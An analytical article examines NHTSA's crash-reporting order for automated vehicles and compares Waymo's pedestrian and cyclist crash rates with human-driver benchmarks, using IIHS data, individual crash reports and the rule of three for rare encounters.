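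The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The report is due within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. The order's definition of vulnerable road users includes wheelchair users and, unlike some other definitions, motorcyclists. Crashes that caused only property damage go into a monthly report. When the damage is probably $1,000 or less, the company must report the crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

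The earlier, broader rule covered any crash that "involved" a vulnerable road user, whether or not a vehicle struck them, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). If a skateboarder rides into a stopped robotaxi and leaves unhurt, the crash may now go unreported because the car arguably didn't strike him.

The revision also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly filings from companies with no crashes. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the revised version drops some reporting and does little about companies that under-report.

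Companies write the crash narratives themselves, often before they know all the facts. They must send updates if they learn more, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that they don't have to seek out more information. They can also ask to keep the narrative confidential. The reports don't assign fault. NHTSA compares them with police and media reports, but it can still receive an incomplete account. In 2024 it announced a consent order with Cruise, which had not fully reported a crash in which its car dragged a woman.

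Companies don't have to report near misses or how many miles they drive. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects requests to require both, and to add independent verification, mainly because of the extra work. The agency describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects. That is a fair defence, since one report of a dragged pedestrian is reason enough to investigate. But a crash count doesn't measure the risk to pedestrians without the mileage to divide it by.

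### Mostly cars that someone else hit

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. The automated driving system (ADS) had been engaged within 30 seconds of each crash, though a human had sometimes taken over before the impact. In about 60% of the crashes with the ADS engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still. Of the 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles, 31% were rear-end collisions, and in 97% of those the other vehicle ran into the automated one.

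This analysis includes few pedestrians. It groups them with animals, and the combined category accounts for 21 of the 144 crashes in which the car hit something in front of it. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents the same data but separates the two. Pedestrians appear to account for about 5%, or roughly six, of the 127 frontal impacts with the ADS engaged. Neither presentation gives a share for cyclists or scooter riders.

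A study by IIHS, which also ran the reflective clothing tests, gives a fuller count. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates they had 977 incidents, and after removing those that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes, they had 736. They read the narratives and counted a person as involved only if there was physical contact:

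| Person involved | Crashes | Share of 736 | Serious enough to report to police, or possibly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 39 | 5.3% | 6 |
| Cyclist | 20 | 2.7% | 5 |
| User of a small device such as an e-scooter | 10 | 1.4% | 4 |
| Motorcyclist | 14 | 1.9% | 5 |

The difference between six pedestrians and 39 probably comes from how NHTSA sorts crashes. A crash in which someone walks into the side of a car isn't a frontal impact, and may be among the 71 crashes in the agency's "other" group.

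The automated vehicle did the striking in only three of the 20 more serious crashes, but Teoh and colleagues judged that it was, or may have been, the main contributor in six, including three of the five with cyclists. A car can cause a crash by moving into the path of a cyclist, who then hits it. The switch from "involved" to "strike" could therefore remove some informative cases, at least where nobody goes to hospital.

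### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo is the only one of these companies that publishes enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. Teoh and colleagues compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Because people report only some of their crashes to the police, the researchers counted only the Waymo crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They found 64 in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

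Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury. In September 2026, the company announced that its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists than human drivers did.

| Comparison | Person involved | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
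|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Waymo | Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 0.08 (0.03–0.16) |
| Waymo | Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 0.14 (0.06–0.26) |

A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. The intervals for Waymo's own figures are somewhat too narrow because they include uncertainty in its crash counts but not in the human benchmark.

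The IIHS results for pedestrians and cyclists are inconclusive, with data that fit anything from a large reduction in crashes to a substantial increase. Waymo's results look decisive, partly because Waymo has driven five times the IIHS study's mileage since the study period began, and partly because its benchmark for human drivers is much higher. That benchmark is 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate for police-reported pedestrian crashes is 0.08. The two cyclist benchmarks differ by a factor of almost five.

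Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so it raises its benchmark for human drivers by a factor of 1/0.68, or about 1.5. This national estimate may not fit Waymo's cities, but the correction can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Without it, human drivers would still be expected to have 63 such crashes, compared with Waymo's seven.

Location probably explains most of the remaining difference. IIHS used whole urbanised areas, including suburbs where few people walk or cycle. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's method seems fairer for comparing pedestrian and cyclist crashes, though it relies on a model of how risk varies across a city.

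Applying the lower IIHS rates to Waymo's 271.3 million miles gives a harsh test. Human drivers would then be expected to have about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes. Seven is still clearly below 23. Nine is below 14 too, but with counts this small the difference could easily be chance. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do is therefore strong, while the size of the benefit for cyclists depends a good deal on the benchmark. (The test is harsh because Waymo counts even minor alleged injuries, many of which a human driver would never report.)

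An earlier Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found significant reductions for both groups over 56.7 million miles, not many more than the IIHS study covered.

Another objection to the human benchmark is that it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person could. Teoh and colleagues point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their comparison were empty, which left fewer people to be hurt. This lowers the overall injury rate but hardly affects injuries to pedestrians. Quartz (2026) reports the concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. This is mainly a reason not to extend the results to other places, since the benchmark comes from the same cities.

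No comparison exists for scooter and skateboard riders. Teoh and colleagues had to leave them out because police data don't identify them. Waymo's published crash types cover pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but there is no separate type for scooter and skateboard riders.

### What a crash report says about perception

That leaves the individual reports. NHTSA publishes them as a data file, and the tracking site Platform Aeronaut reproduces them one by one.

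Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13025* describes a Waymo in Los Angeles that slowed to yield to a skateboarder coming towards it in its lane, late one evening in October 2025. A passenger car then hit the Waymo from behind at the left rear corner. Nobody reported an injury.

If the account is right, the car detected the skateboarder in the dark and its planner responded, which is better news about perception than most crash reports contain. The account doesn't show whether the software labelled him a skateboarder or a pedestrian, because a company employee may have chosen the word afterwards. The form also lists the crash as one with a passenger car, so a search for crashes with people outside vehicles could easily miss it.

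In April 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco ran into a skateboard with nobody on it. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14583*, this happened just after midday in clear weather. The car was heading west in the leftmost lane, slowing for a left turn, when the board rolled south over the crosswalk and into its path. The front left tyre hit the board at 15 mph.

The board was rolling south and the car was heading west, so the board came from the car's right and must have crossed most of the car's width before it hit the left tyre. It was therefore in front of the car just before the impact, though other vehicles may have hidden it until then. The detector may have missed a thin board so close to the ground, or the software may have detected it too late, or detected it in time and judged it safe to drive over. All three explanations are consistent with the narrative. The car was slowing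 for its turn, but it is unclear from the narrative whether it also braked for the board.

The crash record doesn't mention the rider either. A rolling skateboard usually means someone has just fallen off it or is about to run after it, so a careful driver would look for that person. A log of the car's detections and predicted paths would show whether the software did anything similar.

In the third report, a scooter rider hit a Waymo in San Francisco in June 2025, two weeks before the new rules began. The Waymo was travelling at 18 mph and passing an SUV that was stopped or moving very slowly in the oncoming lane. The rider came out from behind the SUV, apparently clipped its corner, crossed the centre line and hit the rear of the Waymo's left side, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10977*. The rider stayed upright and left the scene. Waymo filed the report because a vulnerable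 road user had "influenced the driving task", a reason the current order no longer lists.

At 18 mph the car covers 8 metres per second. If the rider came into view 1.5 metres from its side and was moving at 5 metres per second, contact followed 0.3 seconds later, after the car had moved 2.4 metres. The Jaguar is about 4.7 metres long, so given the point of contact, its front had probably already passed the rider when they appeared. Braking could hardly have helped, however good the detector was. Whether the car should have passed the SUV more slowly or further away is a separate question, as it was in Santa Monica.

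Reports about stationary cars reveal even less. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a passenger car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and threw the bicycle into the front of a stopped Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A simple count would include this as a serious-injury crash involving a driverless car, yet nothing in the account suggests that the Waymo did anything wrong. When a scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox in 2025, the collision itself looked minor, but what the car did next revealed a perception problem.

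A crash narrative can show that a car detected someone if the car yielded to them. Sometimes it can also show that no car could have reacted in time. It normally can't show when the software detected a person, how it classified them or where it predicted they would go. Crash records also leave out cases in which a car never detected someone but happened not to hit them.

### No collisions in N miles

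If the records contained no collisions with a rare group, such as people who push their wheelchairs backwards, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three could estimate how high the true collision rate might still be.

If collisions happen at random at a true rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is

e^(−rN).

If a fleet has driven N miles without a collision, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above about 3/N per mile. At a rate of 3/N, the chance of driving N miles without a collision is about 5%.

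Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which Waymo's table shows as a 100% reduction. But the upper bound on their crash rate is 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same record. The cars also had no such crashes in Los Angeles, over 67.1 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.045, well below the benchmark of 0.15, so the Los Angeles record is much stronger evidence that the cars have fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

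For a rare group, encounters matter more than miles. Say a Waymo meets someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair once every million miles. (The real figure is unknown.) In 271 million miles the fleet would have had 271 such encounters. If none ended in a collision, the upper bound would be

3/271 ≈ 1.1%,

or one collision in every 90 encounters. No one would accept that risk for pedestrians in general.

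A 1% risk would barely show in the overall record. It would produce about three injuries over the whole distance, raising Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes from seven to ten, which would still be 89% below the human benchmark of 93.

None of these analyses counts wheelchair users separately, so even the zero is hypothetical. IIHS (2026) has asked NHTSA for monthly mileage, one record per crash and fewer redactions. These changes would make rates for pedestrians and cyclists much easier to calculate, but data on rare encounters would still be scarce. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 encounters with a backward-moving wheelchair ends in a collision, the fleet would need 30,000 such encounters without a collision. If one occurred every million miles, that would take 30 billion miles, about 110 times as far as Waymo has driven.
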